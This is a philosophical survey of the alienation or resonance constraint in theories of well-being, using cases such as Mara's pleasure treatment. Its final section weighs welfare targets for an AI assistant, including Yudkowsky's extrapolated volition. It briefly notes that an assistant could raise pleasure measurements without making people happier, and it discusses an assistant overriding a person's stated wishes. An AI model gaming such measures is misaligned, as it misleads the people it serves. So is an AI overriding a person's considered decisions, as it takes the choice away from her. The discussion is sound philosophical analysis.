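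Van der Deijl uses the case *Fortuneteller* to argue that the narrow reading permits severe alienation. Sophie's new relationship is going extremely well. A very reliable fortuneteller tells her that it will end in a miserable marriage that both partners will regret, and that everyone's desires would be better satisfied if she went back to her ex-boyfriend. Sophie finds the idea of going back thoroughly unattractive. Her ex is still the better choice on the desire theory, and the narrow reading gives no grounds for objecting, since she would come to want that life once she was living it. Van der Deijl thinks a conception of alienation that doesn't apply to Sophie must be wrong.

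He contrasts Sophie with a pupil who looks forward to learning the piano but finds it boring as soon as the lessons begin. The narrow reading rules out the claim that playing is good in itself for this pupil, but her alienation doesn't seem any worse than Sophie's. If the narrow reading forbids the pupil's alienation and allows Sophie's, its defenders can't justify it simply by saying that alienation is intolerable.

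A subjectivist may object that Ben must find *something* appealing in a comfortable adult life, such as good food or a nice home. Van der Deijl replies by imagining Abby, who is exactly like Ben except that she finds the career slightly attractive. She would be almost as alienated by it as he is. Van der Deijl adds that if only the food and the home could count towards Ben's well-being, studying would probably no longer be the best option for him, yet the desire theorist still ranks it first. Dorsey's claim about degrees makes the problem worse, because the life with the most value for Ben is the one he now values least.

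On hedonism, van der Deijl considers the view that pleasures are feelings that feel good, whatever the person thinks of them. A dieter can decide against a slice of cake and still find it tempting. An ascetic can disapprove of a pleasure and still be attracted to it as a feeling, or it wouldn't feel good to him. Pleasure thus attracts people whenever they have it, which is all the narrow reading requires. Hawkins similarly describes an involuntary, low-level welcome that people give to pleasure even when they are ashamed of it. Hedonists who define pleasure as a sensation plus an attitude towards it still face Fletcher's objection about the ascetic, but Hawkins suggests they could say the sensation alone is good, or accept any mental state with a built-in welcome.

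The subjectivist should accept the narrow reading. Railton's requirement was about what a person's good is, and his condition "at least if he were rational and aware" already allowed for people who don't yet see the appeal of something. Sophie is estranged from a forecast and a decision, and nobody claims that life with her ex is benefiting her now. Our sympathy for her probably also reflects her loyalty to the man she loves, which gives her a reason to stay with him, but not obviously a self-interested one.

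That leaves subjectivism without an advantage over hedonism, as van der Deijl argues. But the alienation objection was mainly directed at lists that include things like knowledge, and the narrow reading still counts against those. When Mara studies in life B, she feels no attraction to what she is learning. Hedonists and subjectivists can both use the narrow reading to deny that this knowledge benefits her, even though they disagree about why her pleasure benefits her. Van der Deijl grants that the narrow reading is attractive in its own right, but he thinks its supporters need a better argument than an appeal to alienation.

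### Alwood's four requirements

Alwood suspects that people have been running different ideas together under one name. He separates four requirements on anything that is good in itself for a person:

- **Fit:** it must fit her.
- **Alienation:** she must not be alienated from it.
- **Affect:** it must not leave her emotionally cold.
- **Authority:** she must have deemed it good, using her authority over her own life.

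He thinks fit is only a metaphor until someone explains it. Authority is more definite, but assuming it means assuming that a person's attitudes settle what is good for her, which objectivists deny. A subjectivist can answer that Dorsey argues for this claim from what it is to be a valuer, rather than assuming it, so his opponents have to find fault with that argument.

Alwood rejects the alienation requirement altogether, because he thinks people on every side must admit that someone can benefit from a thing while being alienated from it. His example is John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. Suppose one of John's everyday desires is satisfied. He agrees that he wanted the thing and got it, but insists that it does nothing for him. A desire theorist must say that John benefited and is mistaken. John could make this mistake all the time, perhaps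 even taking every benefit for a harm. He would then be substantially alienated from his own good, on a theory that was supposed to prevent this.

The example counts against the view that people always recognise their own benefits. It is a weaker objection to Railton, who required that a good engage the person, not that she recognise it as a benefit. If John wanted a warm coat and is pleased to have one, the coat engages him, whatever he believes about benefits. Alwood adds that John's emotions could fail to match what benefits him as badly as his opinions do. But if John wants the coat, gets it and feels nothing, many people will doubt that he has benefited, and the example becomes an objection to the desire theory.

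Alwood accepts that John may not be *completely* alienated, and he finds it plausible that nobody benefits from something she is completely alienated from. He points out that a hedonist can accept this too, because feeling pleasure is a way of not being completely alienated. He and van der Deijl therefore reach similar conclusions through different arguments. They disagree about what follows for subjectivists, since Alwood doesn't assume that subjectivists ever meant to base their case on an independent theory of alienation.

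Alwood thinks the affect requirement is the most promising of the four. On his version, something is good in itself for a person only if she has some positive feeling about it. This implies that nothing can benefit her without improving her experience. He cites the common saying that what you don't know can't hurt you, and Shelly Kagan's argument that a person's well-being is a state of that person, so it can't improve unless something in her changes. Others find this much too restrictive. James Griffin remarked that someone who wants to accomplish something doesn't just want a sense of accomplishment. Hawkins, too, worded her constraint so that people could benefit from things they never hear about. The mother may therefore benefit from her daughter's unreported safety on Hawkins's version, but not on Alwood's.

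If Alwood is right, many subjectivists fail the test they set for others. A person may feel nothing when her desire is satisfied or when she gets what Railton's adviser wishes for her, and someone full of self-loathing might be unmoved even by what she endorses. An objective-list theorist can pass the test by building a positive feeling into every item on the list, for example by counting friendship only when it involves some warmth.

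Subjectivists can respond by changing the attitude they rely on. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025) defends the view that whatever a person takes pleasure in is good for her. As long as taking pleasure in something involves feeling, this theory meets the affect requirement while still making what benefits her depend on her attitude. A hedonic subjectivist would agree with Alwood that knowledge doesn't benefit Mara in life B, so the affect requirement doesn't favour objectivists either. Fanciullo later gave feeling a central place in his own Engagement Constraint.

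Königs (2022), in *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?*, argues that there is no satisfactory way to state the idea that a good must fit or resonate with a person, which some philosophers have called the "beating heart" of subjectivism. Hawkins's final version is at least clear, and it gives definite answers about Samia and Mara. But hedonists can accept it too, so it can't be what sets subjectivism apart.

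### Mara before and after the treatment

Suppose that Mara loved learning until she was thirty, when she started the treatment and lost all interest within weeks. If she stopped, the interest would return. She therefore has an option that the earlier comparison left out, life C, in which she is off the treatment, learns a great deal and loves doing so. On the invented scale, life C has 5 points each for pleasure, knowledge and achievement. Life A, in which she stays on the treatment, has 9, 1 and 1.

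Suppose also that before she started, the thought of engineered pleasure left her cold, although ordinary pleasures attracted her. A list theorist who weights the goods equally, and counts only those that meet the requirement, will get these totals:

| | Life A | Life C |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading, deciding before treatment | 9 | 15 |
| Narrow reading, deciding on treatment | 9 | 15 |
| Broad reading, deciding before treatment | 0 | 15 |
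| Broad reading, deciding on treatment | 9 | 5 |

On the narrow reading, each good counts if Mara welcomes it while she has it. Her engineered pleasure meets this condition, as do the knowledge and achievement in life C, so the totals are the same whenever she decides. This list theorist will advise her not to start the treatment and, if she has started, to stop. A hedonist can also accept the narrow reading, but will prefer life A by 9 to 5 and advise her to start and not to stop. The narrow reading doesn't settle which of them is right, but it implies that each one's advice about starting and about reversing should agree, apart from the burden of changing over and the years already gone.

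On the broad reading, the advice reverses. Before treatment, the pleasure in life A counts for nothing because it doesn't appeal to her. Once she is on the treatment, the knowledge and achievement in life C count for nothing for the same reason. So she ought to refuse the treatment, but if someone gave it to her without her knowledge, she ought to stay on it. It is hard to accept that which life is better for her depends on which one she is leading when she chooses. A clinic could make its treatment the best thing for people by giving it to them before asking. Scoring the pleasure at zero also implies that years of intense happiness would do her no good, merely because the prospect didn't appeal to her beforehand.

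*Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) includes a marriage example with the opposite pattern. You know that you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single, whereas Mara will prefer whichever life she leads. Bykvist concludes, among other things, that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant. On this view, Mara's earlier coolness towards the treatment doesn't count against life A, and her present indifference doesn't count against life C, which agrees with the narrow reading.

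The matter is less settled when a person's conflicting attitudes come from different periods of life. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, imagines someone who in youth preferred adventure to the quiet old age he expected, but who prefers the quiet once he is old. Bykvist proposes a constraint he calls diagonalism, roughly that each period should count according to how the person feels about it at the time. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues against it. If Moreno is right, Mara's fifties might be somewhat worse for her because of what she thought at twenty-five about spending them on the treatment, and her studious twenties might also be worse because of what she thinks of them at fifty.

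Desire theorists have a further problem with timing. Suppose that at twenty-five Mara wanted to be able to read Greek by fifty. At fifty, on a reduced dose and under pressure from her relative, she can read it but doesn't care. Did she benefit, and if so, when? Some desire theorists hold that she benefits when she gets what she wanted, but this violates the narrow requirement because Greek bores her at fifty. Others place the benefit at the time of the desire, so that she was better off at twenty-five because of something that happened twenty-five years later. On a third view, she benefits only if the desire and its object exist at the same time, so the Greek does her no good. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, notes that list theorists don't have this difficulty, since they can say that people benefit when they have the goods. Paul Forrester also asks whether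 a person must know that her desire has been satisfied. Van der Deijl was right that Ben passes the narrow test on all three views, but only because Ben still wants his career when he has it.

On Hawkins's account, what Mara lost by starting the treatment is the difference between the life she has and a better one she could have had. Hawkins can therefore explain the loss without saying that knowledge is good for her now. This also answers the perfectionist's complaint that someone could remove a loss by removing the person's ability to feel it. Mara's earlier love of learning is evidence of what life C would be like, but it does not itself make learning good for her now. If the treatment had permanently destroyed that interest, life C would no longer be open to her, and stopping would take away pleasure and give her little in return. Starting would still have been a bad choice if life C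 was better, but stopping would not repair the damage.

Mara's relative therefore has a better argument for a break from the treatment than for a compulsory course. If she stopped for a few months and her interest returned, she could compare the two lives knowing that life C was available. If it didn't return, he could offer her only something like life B, which on the narrow reading is worth less to her than the life she already has.

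## Feeling instead of valuing: weaker versions of the requirement, 2023 to 2026

If Mara stopped the treatment for a few months and joined a geology course, she might enjoy the course without thinking that knowing about mountains matters. Plenty of people love pub quizzes but consider trivia worthless. Dorsey holds that something is good for a person only if she values it, so on his view the knowledge would not be good in itself for Mara, however much she enjoyed getting it. Since 2023 several philosophers have argued that feeling matters more than valuing, or that the tie between a person's attitudes and her good can be looser than Dorsey thought. On these views, knowledge can more easily be good for Mara, but we also have to ask whether engineered pleasure engages the person who feels it.

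### Babies, dogs and one unusual adult

Fanciullo, whose article appeared online in December 2023 and in print in January 2025, takes Dorsey's version as the leading interpretation of Railton and thinks it is too demanding. Babies, cats and dogs can't value anything in Dorsey's sense. If things were good for a creature only when it valued them, warmth and health wouldn't be good for a baby.

Dorsey can avoid this result by limiting his claim to creatures that can value things, but then he needs one account of what is good for adults and another for babies. Fanciullo doubts that we mean something different when we call happiness good for a baby than when we call it good for ourselves. The split also has the odd consequence that a toddler's delight in splashing would stop benefiting her once she was old enough to value things, unless she valued it.

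Fanciullo also objects that Dorsey's version of the requirement implies that one unusual person could refute almost any theory of well-being. Suppose a man spends his life eating, dancing, reading and playing, and enjoys all of it, but never values enjoyment. On Dorsey's version, the enjoyment isn't good for him. Hedonists say that pleasure is good for everyone who has it, so this man would refute hedonism, and a similar man would refute desire theories or objective list theories. Sarch used much the same result against Rosati. Fanciullo finds it far more plausible that the man's life was at least somewhat better than one spent staring at a wall without emotion.

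The comparison with staring at a wall works well for enjoyment, but Fanciullo concedes too much by extending it to many other proposed goods. Arneson could imagine that his poet Samantha wrote many excellent poems but felt nothing about them, and ask whether her life was no better than one spent staring at a wall. If this kind of intuition can defeat the requirement that a person value a good, it can also defeat the requirement that she feel something about it. Fanciullo would have to reply that the intuition fades once all feeling is gone, which may be true, but Arneson denies it.

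### Why wanting is not enough

Fanciullo rejects replacing valuing with wanting, even though babies and dogs want things, because of an example that Warren Quinn published in 1993. In the example, Radio Man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He isn't trying to hear music or news, and he doesn't like flipping switches. He is motivated to turn on radios, but nothing about doing so appeals to him, and it seems to do him no good.

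The same problem arises in the more ordinary case of Ann, who finds her job tedious and meaningless. She goes to the meetings, so she must have some motive for going. If having a motive were enough for engagement, her job would engage her, and a theory on which it is good in itself for her would not be alienating.

Fanciullo thinks that Radio Man and Ann both lack *affective engagement*, meaning some positive feeling, however slight. His examples include liking pizza, enjoying reality television and yearning for one more cigarette. A person can have such feelings about something without thinking it is worth having, and a dog can have them about its dinner.

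He also drops the demand that the feeling be about the good itself. He imagines someone who doesn't value friendship but whose friendships have given him a great deal of joy and affection. If we told this man that his friendships had been good for him, he might disagree, but we wouldn't be cutting him off from his own good as we would if we praised Ann's family to her. Fanciullo's Engagement Constraint is therefore:

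*Something is intrinsically good for a person only if her having it involves affective engagement on her part, that is, some positive feeling in connection with it.*

Hedonism easily meets the requirement, because pleasure is itself a positive feeling and people don't also have to enjoy it. A desire theory that counts every desire fails, since it implies that Radio Man benefits each time a radio comes on, but one that counts only desires involving some feeling succeeds. Fanciullo also considers a typical objective list of life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, rational activity, religion and happiness. Play, friendship and happiness involve feeling, and aesthetic experience may, but people can have knowledge or a religion without feeling anything good about it.

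Fanciullo thinks Fletcher's shorter list satisfies the constraint. But achievement, which is on that list, may fail it, because the aim Fletcher requires for achievement can be so slight that it comes with no positive feeling.

Fanciullo does not make entirely clear whether the constraint ever lets knowledge benefit anyone. In places he writes as if having a good necessarily involves feeling, which would remove knowledge from the list for everybody, since some people learn things and feel nothing about them. But under the test he derives from the constraint, something isn't good for a particular person if she has it and feels nothing positive in connection with it. On this reading, geology can be good for a student who loves it but not for a classmate who takes it only because it is compulsory. This reading suits his argument better, because Ann's case is about what is good for Ann, and other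 people may love their jobs.

Fanciullo's constraint is less strict than Alwood's affect requirement. A mother who longs for her daughter to be safe has a positive feeling connected with her daughter's safety even if she hears no news of it. Fanciullo can therefore allow that she benefits, though he would have to explain what happens to the feeling when she is busy with something else. He is stricter than Hawkins, however, because he requires a feeling, whereas Hawkins accepted a favourable judgement as a positive response.

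### Pleasures that nobody welcomes

Fanciullo assumes that pleasure engages whoever feels it. This assumption is safe if an experience counts as a pleasure only because the person likes or wants it, but not on felt-quality theories, which define pleasure by how it feels. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble argues that hedonists should accept a felt-quality theory. He also names the resonance constraint as one of three objections that have left hedonism with relatively few defenders.

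Felt-quality hedonism allows for pleasures that nobody welcomes. People with pain asymbolia are indifferent to their own pain, and on one interpretation they feel it without the usual dislike. Something similar might happen with pleasure, especially if it is very intense, lasts a very long time, or comes from a source the person finds objectionable. Engineered pleasure could meet all three conditions, and the German patient found his highest setting a little too intense.

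Van der Deijl and Hawkins hold that people always welcome the pleasure they feel, at least at a low level. If this welcome is an attitude, nothing guarantees that it comes with every pleasant feeling. If it is only a further feeling, the person has two feelings instead of one and may dislike both. Saying that pleasure feels good by definition doesn't help. This could mean that people necessarily like the feeling, which is the point in dispute. Or it could mean that the feeling is valuable whether they like it or not, and then pleasure is an objective good that can alienate people just as knowledge can.

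### Loosening the connection

A recent defence of felt-quality hedonism accepts that people can have unwelcome pleasures and loosens the requirement instead. It sets four tests for any version of the requirement:

- It should capture what people find compelling in Railton's idea.
- It should appeal to people who hold different theories of well-being.
- It should be distinct from subjectivism.
- It should rule out some theories.

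The usual version, which requires a favouring attitude towards each particular good, does badly on the third test. A hedonist who claimed that nothing could benefit a person unless it involved pleasure, and then pointed out that hedonism met this condition, would persuade only other hedonists. A subjectivist who requires an attitude towards every good, and then praises subjectivism for meeting that requirement, is in much the same position. The usual version also rules out Railton's own account, on which something can be good for a person who would be drawn to it only if she were better informed.

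A case called *Knowledge Lover* suggests that the usual version also fails the first test. A man has arranged his life around learning. He leaves encyclopedias about the house, does an hour of research every night, and keeps up only with friends who like to explain things over coffee. One day, while he has the flu, he reads an encyclopedia entry and feels nothing about what he has learned. On the usual version, the knowledge can't be good for him. Yet it has far more to do with what he cares about than it would for Joe, who has never wanted to learn anything.

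We could accommodate the man with flu by accepting an attitude towards a *kind* of thing in place of an attitude towards the particular thing. *Bee-Keeping* requires something looser still. Bea inherited a hive from her parents and thinks keeping bees is a waste of time, but it always calms her, and she welcomes the calm. Cici has the same low opinion of bee-keeping and finds it frustrating, but she likes the back massage her partner gives her while she does it. Both women enjoy something while they tend the bees, but only Bea's enjoyment comes from the bee-keeping, so it seems to suit her better.

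These cases support two looser versions of the requirement:

- **Non-accidental connection:** something can be good for a person only if it, or the kind of thing it is, has a non-accidental connection to her favouring attitudes.
- **Capacity to care:** something can be good for a person only if she could care about it, or about that kind of thing, while remaining recognisably herself.

The capacity to care is close to what Rosati required in 1996. Both versions still rule out a list on which knowledge benefits someone who is constitutionally unable to care about it, so they pass the fourth test.

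A non-accidental connection can be defined in two ways. Either something about bee-keeping itself explains Bea's favouring attitude, directly or indirectly, or the bee-keeping and the attitude would go together in enough similar situations. The two definitions can give different answers when someone tampers with a person's rewards. Suppose Mara's clinic programs her device to release pleasure only when she finishes a chapter of a geology book. Learning and welcome feelings would then go together in every similar situation in which she has the device, so the connection is non-accidental by the second definition. But nothing about geology explains the pleasure, any more than bee-keeping explains Cici's massage. The first definition gives the better answer in this case, provided that we don't treat the clinic's wiring as an indirect explanation. Otherwise anyone could make any activity suit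 a person by rewarding her with pleasure for doing it.

A requirement that people only be able to care about a good may be too weak. Almost anyone could come to love classical music and still be recognisable, but classical music does not seem good in itself for someone who is unmoved by it and always will be. The hedonist can reply that such a person might not be recognisable if she came to love it, since she may have no interest in music, art, history or harmony that could lead to that love. Caring about pleasure, by contrast, would never make a human being unrecognisable, because humans evolved to like pleasant feelings.

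The reply is plausible for pleasure but hard to believe for music, because people take up opera at fifty after meeting a new neighbour and remain recognisably the same people to their old friends. The hedonist can instead rely on non-accidental connection, since music has no such connection to the attitudes of someone it has never moved.

The problem with non-accidental connection is that it depends on how broadly kinds of goods are defined. A hedonist can say that a pleasure a woman hates meets the requirement because she, like nearly everyone, likes pleasure in general. But a list theorist can argue the same way about knowledge. Mara is presumably glad to know who is coming to dinner, so she likes some knowledge, and geology is knowledge. To exclude geology, the hedonist has to use narrower kinds. But if she separates geology from gossip, her opponent can separate engineered pleasure from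 ordinary pleasure and require a connection to each.

*White Picket Fence* raises the same concern against subjectivists. Hannah has wanted a house with a white picket fence for years, and she thinks a good life for her would include one. When she gets the house, she still wants and values it, so it fully meets Dorsey's requirement, but she feels empty. A modest conclusion is that a life can't go well on the whole unless the person feels good at least some of the time, even if some things can benefit her without her enjoying them. Hedonism guarantees this, but a theory that counts satisfied desires without considering feelings does not.

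### Taking pleasure in things

Daniel Pallies deals with cases like Hannah's by building pleasure into subjectivism. According to his *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, a person's attitude makes something good for her if and only if she is disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for her if and only if she is disposed to take displeasure in it. He thinks this also supplies a definition of affective engagement, which other writers had explained mostly through examples. On his view, it is nothing more than taking pleasure or displeasure in something.

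Taking pleasure in a thing requires more than getting pleasure from it. If a solar flare caused a man to feel pleasure, he wouldn't be taking pleasure in solar flares. For that, he would need a pleasant experience that represented a solar flare. In life B, Mara's pleasure comes from the treatment, so she isn't taking pleasure in what she learns.

Pallies thinks that the things people take pleasure in are good for them in addition to the pleasure, so he isn't a hedonist. He describes an inexperienced violinist at a party who is thrilled by the idea of being the centre of attention. She is so absorbed in playing that she never learns whether anyone listened. If they did, Pallies says, her life contains one more good thing, although she feels the same either way. He can therefore say, as most people want to, that users of the experience machine miss out on something good when they take pleasure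 in a great novel that they haven't written.

His best argument that valuing is not enough concerns a woman called Eva. Her parents always told her that walking through the park was better than walking through the city, and she accepted this without reflection. As an adult she values her walks to work through the park and believes they are good for her. But she has never enjoyed one, looked forward to one, or felt pleased to have finished one. If these opinions gradually faded, she wouldn't seem to lose anything, whereas a painter who stopped enjoying painting would lose a great deal.

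David Chalmers challenges the requirement of feeling by imagining philosophical Vulcans, who are conscious but never feel pleasure or displeasure. They still want to advance science, help those around them and perhaps raise a family. If success benefits them, both Fanciullo and Pallies are wrong. Fanciullo answers that a Vulcan's goals are no different from Radio Man's. Pallies asks what wanting something is like for a Vulcan, without any excitement, worry, frustration or pride, and he thinks Chalmers needs to describe this.

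Pallies's question is fair, but Fanciullo's comparison of the Vulcans to Radio Man is not. Radio Man sees nothing good in turning on radios, whereas a Vulcan who helps a sick neighbour can say why it is worth doing. Someone who agrees with Dorsey will think this is enough for the Vulcan to benefit when she succeeds, and someone who agrees with Fanciullo will think it isn't. The Vulcan example is unlikely to change either person's mind.

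### Enjoyed learning and unwelcome bliss

Suppose we change one detail of life B, so that Mara enjoys her studies and her work although she still sees no value in them. If she values only pleasure, a list theorist who counts only what she values prefers life A by 9 to 6 on the invented scale. If he instead counts everything she enjoys, he prefers life B, which is worth 16, while life A is worth at most 11.

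So knowledge can be good for Mara if she would enjoy it, even though she does not value it. This doesn't show that it *is* good for her, because a hedonist will say that only the enjoyment is good for her and still prefer life A. But the list theorist no longer has to worry that his view alienates her. In the original life B, where she feels nothing for her studies, the knowledge still does her no good in itself under Fanciullo's constraint.

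Mara's relative also has an easier question to investigate. Finding out whether Mara could come to value learning might take years, but she could probably tell within a few weeks whether she enjoyed a geology course. She would have to try it off the treatment, or on a very low dose, because on a full dose she would feel happy in every class and it would be hard to tell whether the geology had anything to do with it.

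Engineered pleasure has to meet the same standard as knowledge. Mara welcomes hers, so it passes on every version of the requirement. Vera's case is harder. She refuses the treatment, but suppose a doctor gives it to her anyway, and she feels the pleasure without welcoming it. In the table, "yes" means only that the requirement allows the thing to be good in itself for her.

| | Learning Mara enjoys but doesn't value | Learning that leaves Mara cold | Bliss that Vera doesn't welcome |
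|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsey's valuing requirement | No | No | No |
| Engagement Constraint | Yes | No | Yes, if the feeling appeals to her at all |
| Non-accidental connection | Yes | Only if all knowledge is one kind | Only if all pleasure is one kind |
| Capacity to care | Yes | Yes, if she could care and still be herself | Yes, if she could care and still be herself |

On Dorsey's requirement, the doctor has given Vera nothing that is good for her. This seems too harsh if she feels ecstatic, and her case resembles Fanciullo's case of the man who enjoyed his whole life without valuing enjoyment. On the loosest versions, Vera's objection makes no difference to whether the bliss can benefit her. This seems to ignore her almost as completely as a relative ignores Mara by insisting that geology is good for her.

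Pallies's theory gives a more believable answer. Vera's pleasure is good for her, but being on the treatment is bad for her as long as she takes displeasure in it, so whether she is better off depends on how the two compare. If the treatment also made her happy about being treated, being on it would no longer be bad for her. The doctor could then say that he had benefited her after all, but before the treatment Vera would have found the prospect of such a change even more alarming.

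Pallies isn't sure why pleasure itself is good for people. He is inclined to think that every pleasure is partly directed at itself, so that anyone who feels pleasure also takes pleasure in the feeling, but he admits that this is highly speculative. If it is wrong, he will say that pleasure is good for people whatever their attitudes. He would then accept one objective good, and Vera could ask why it should count as good for her when she doesn't welcome it.

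### What people outside philosophy think

Fanciullo says his constraint explains a near-universal intuition. His evidence is that writers constantly cite Railton's passage, and that hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists have all produced theories that respect the intuition. This is evidence about specialists, and they don't all agree. Arneson rejects the intuition, and Wall and Sobel question it.

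Several experiments have asked people to judge someone else's happiness or well-being. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being: Is it all in your head?*, studied how far such lay judgements depend on the person's psychological state and how far on her outward circumstances. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues (2024), in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, describe a 2019 version of this work. In the first two studies of that version, participants read about a man who feels cheerful and satisfied only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Both before and after learning of the deception, some participants rated whether he was happy, while others rated whether he was doing well or had a good or enviable life.

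The man's cheerfulness had the most influence on all these judgements. The deception made more difference to whether people thought he was doing well or had a good life than to whether they called him happy. In two further experiments, Kneer and Haybron paired good and bad circumstances with good and bad states of mind and asked about six concepts related to well-being. State of mind had by far the larger effect, but circumstances had a "sizeable" one too.

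These results suggest that most people give feelings the greatest weight, as Fanciullo would expect. But they don't show whether an unwanted good can benefit anyone. The deceived man lacks his family's affection, which he presumably wants, whereas Mara in life B has something she doesn't want. A person in good circumstances and a bad mood isn't necessarily alienated either, because she may care a great deal about her circumstances.

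Bronsteen and colleagues come closer. Their participants read about Richard, a gifted painter, and answered the question "How well did Richard's life go for him?" on a scale from 1 (not well at all) to 7 (very well). The researchers worried that lay people might not understand a question about "welfare", so they used this wording instead. Each set of stories varied one factor and kept the others fixed:

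| What varied | High | Neutral | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Happy about his success and throughout his life | Neither happy nor sad | Sad about his success and throughout his life |
| Desire | Always wanted to be a painter | No real desire to paint or to do anything else | Never wanted to be a painter, and wanted to be an athlete |
| Achievement | World-famous | Average talent, mixed success | Almost unknown and poorly regarded |

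All three factors affected the ratings, happiness especially strongly. A second experiment set the factors against each other, for example by pairing high achievement with little happiness, and produced the same overall pattern.

In one of the stories about desire, Richard becomes a celebrated painter without ever having wanted to be a painter. Participants thought his life went better if he wanted what he got. But Richard is equally successful in every story in the set, so the stories don't test whether his success was worth anything to him when he didn't want it. Testing that would require comparing him with an equally reluctant painter who failed.

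The stories about achievement are more revealing. Bronsteen and colleagues told participants that Richard "doesn't care about achievement or recognition" and has a very happy life doing exactly what he wants, so that they wouldn't assume fame made him happier. Participants still rated him higher when he was successful. This is some evidence that many people think a person can benefit from a success he doesn't care about, and it counts against Fanciullo's claim that nearly everyone has the opposite intuition.

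This isn't strong evidence, though. Richard loves painting, so his success as a painter is connected to something that engages him, and Fanciullo could accept that it benefits him. The unsuccessful Richard also has to support himself by other means, which most people would consider a misfortune even for someone indifferent to fame. Participants may also have rated how impressive his life was. Bronsteen and colleagues review other experiments in which people's judgements of whether someone was happy depended partly on whether he was morally good, so approval of a person can affect answers to questions about other things.

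A direct test would use two people like Mara in life B. The two are equally cheerful, for reasons unrelated to learning. Neither cares about knowledge or takes any pleasure in it, but one has learned a great deal and the other hasn't. Participants would judge how well each life goes for the person living it, and separately how much they admire it. If they rated the two lives as equally good for the people living them, that would support Fanciullo without relying on a case as miserable as Ann's. If most of them rated the learned woman's life as better for her, and not only more admirable, they would be agreeing with Arneson.

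## What an AI system should aim at when it tries to benefit people

Mara's relative wants to help one woman he has known for years, whereas a company that releases an AI assistant wants to help millions of strangers, and whatever idea of benefit it trains into the assistant will affect all of them. Suppose Mara has such an assistant. It answers her questions and keeps her diary, and her clinic lets it adjust her dose within safe limits. She tells it to do whatever is good for her. To do that, it needs a welfare target, meaning a description of well-being to promote, or at least a procedure for finding one.

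### Five possible targets

The table shows what five targets would have the assistant do for Mara and for Vera, who refuses the treatment.

| Target | For Mara | For Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Measured pleasure | Keep her on the treatment, at a higher dose if she would feel better still | Press the treatment on her |
| A list of objective goods | Lower the dose and steer her towards study | Support her studies |
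| Current preferences | Leave her as she is | Leave her as she is |
| Better-informed preferences | Whatever Mara-Plus would want for her | Whatever Vera-Plus would want for her |
| Opportunities | Keep a course and a break from the treatment within reach | Keep the treatment within reach |

Aiming at measured pleasure would suit Mara, unless knowledge and achievement are good for her too, in which case the assistant would be helping to deprive her of them. It would alienate Vera by pushing her towards a state she wants nothing to do with. The assistant also can't feel anyone's pleasure, so it would have to rely on ratings, facial expressions or brain activity, and it might find ways to raise these measurements without making the person any happier.

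If an assistant aims at a list of objective goods, Mara is the one at risk of alienation. An assistant that weighted the goods equally would prefer life B and keep recommending courses, and most of what it gave her would mean nothing to her.

An assistant that follows current preferences gives Mara what she asks for, so it can hardly alienate her. But if the treatment destroyed an interest in learning that she used to have, the assistant would be helping to keep her deprived. Haybron and Tiberius's pragmatic subjectivism, which relies on a person's values rather than her passing wants, would give the same result, because Mara's wants and values agree.

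Under the fourth target, a machine would predict what Mara-Plus, Mara's ideal adviser in Railton's sense, would want for her. This could deprive Mara if Mara-Plus kept the engineered tastes, and alienate her if Mara-Plus wanted something for her that she didn't care about. Aiming at opportunities is the least likely to alienate her, since she can ignore an optional course. A perfectionist will still say that she has missed something good if she never takes it.

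### Forecasting what a person would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early attempt to make the fourth target work for AI, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, wrongly guessing that it holds the diamond, which is actually in box B. Fred's *decision* is to ask for box A, but his *volition* is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew the facts. A helper could advise Fred to change his mind, let him look in both boxes, hand him box B, burn box A, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake and learn from it. Most of these would get Fred the diamond, but they differ greatly in how much of the choice they leave to him.

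Forecasts of a person's volition can go wrong in several ways, and Yudkowsky suggests three measures. *Spread* is how unpredictable the volition is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. If the distance is short, she would readily agree with it. If it is medium, she would need long education and argument before she agreed, and if it is long, she would find the volition incomprehensible.

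Fred's volition is at a short distance, since he would change his mind as soon as he saw the diamond. Mara's is further away, because she already knows the facts about learning and no single piece of news would change her mind. If she would come to want knowledge after some months off the treatment and a good course, her volition is at a medium distance. She isn't muddled, since she would be content with whichever life she was leading. But the spread may be large, because the forecast may depend on what happens first. She might become a scholar if she starts with a month off the treatment, but never think about learning if she starts with another year on it.

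Yudkowsky thinks that people should not go far beyond their friends' stated wishes when they help them, because people forecast badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. By this rule, Mara's relative should stop once Mara has heard him out. Yudkowsky does not apply the rule to a machine far more intelligent than any human. He thinks a genie would not be helping Fred if it warned him that his wish was dangerous and then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing.

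Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system built to benefit people should start from humankind's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had matured together for longer. It includes only the wishes on which they would then agree. He hoped the result would be a small set of background rules rather than a plan for each person's life. He meant the proposal only as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace.

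Yudkowsky's most useful suggestion for Mara is about forecasts of what people would value in the distant future. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand now. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecake that exists. The further a forecast is from the present person, the less it can justify pushing her towards something, though it may still justify a warning. If a much-changed Mara would prize geology, the assistant shouldn't fill her week with lectures, but it should warn her before she does anything that would permanently end her ability to learn. A cautious version of the fourth target is therefore close to the fifth.

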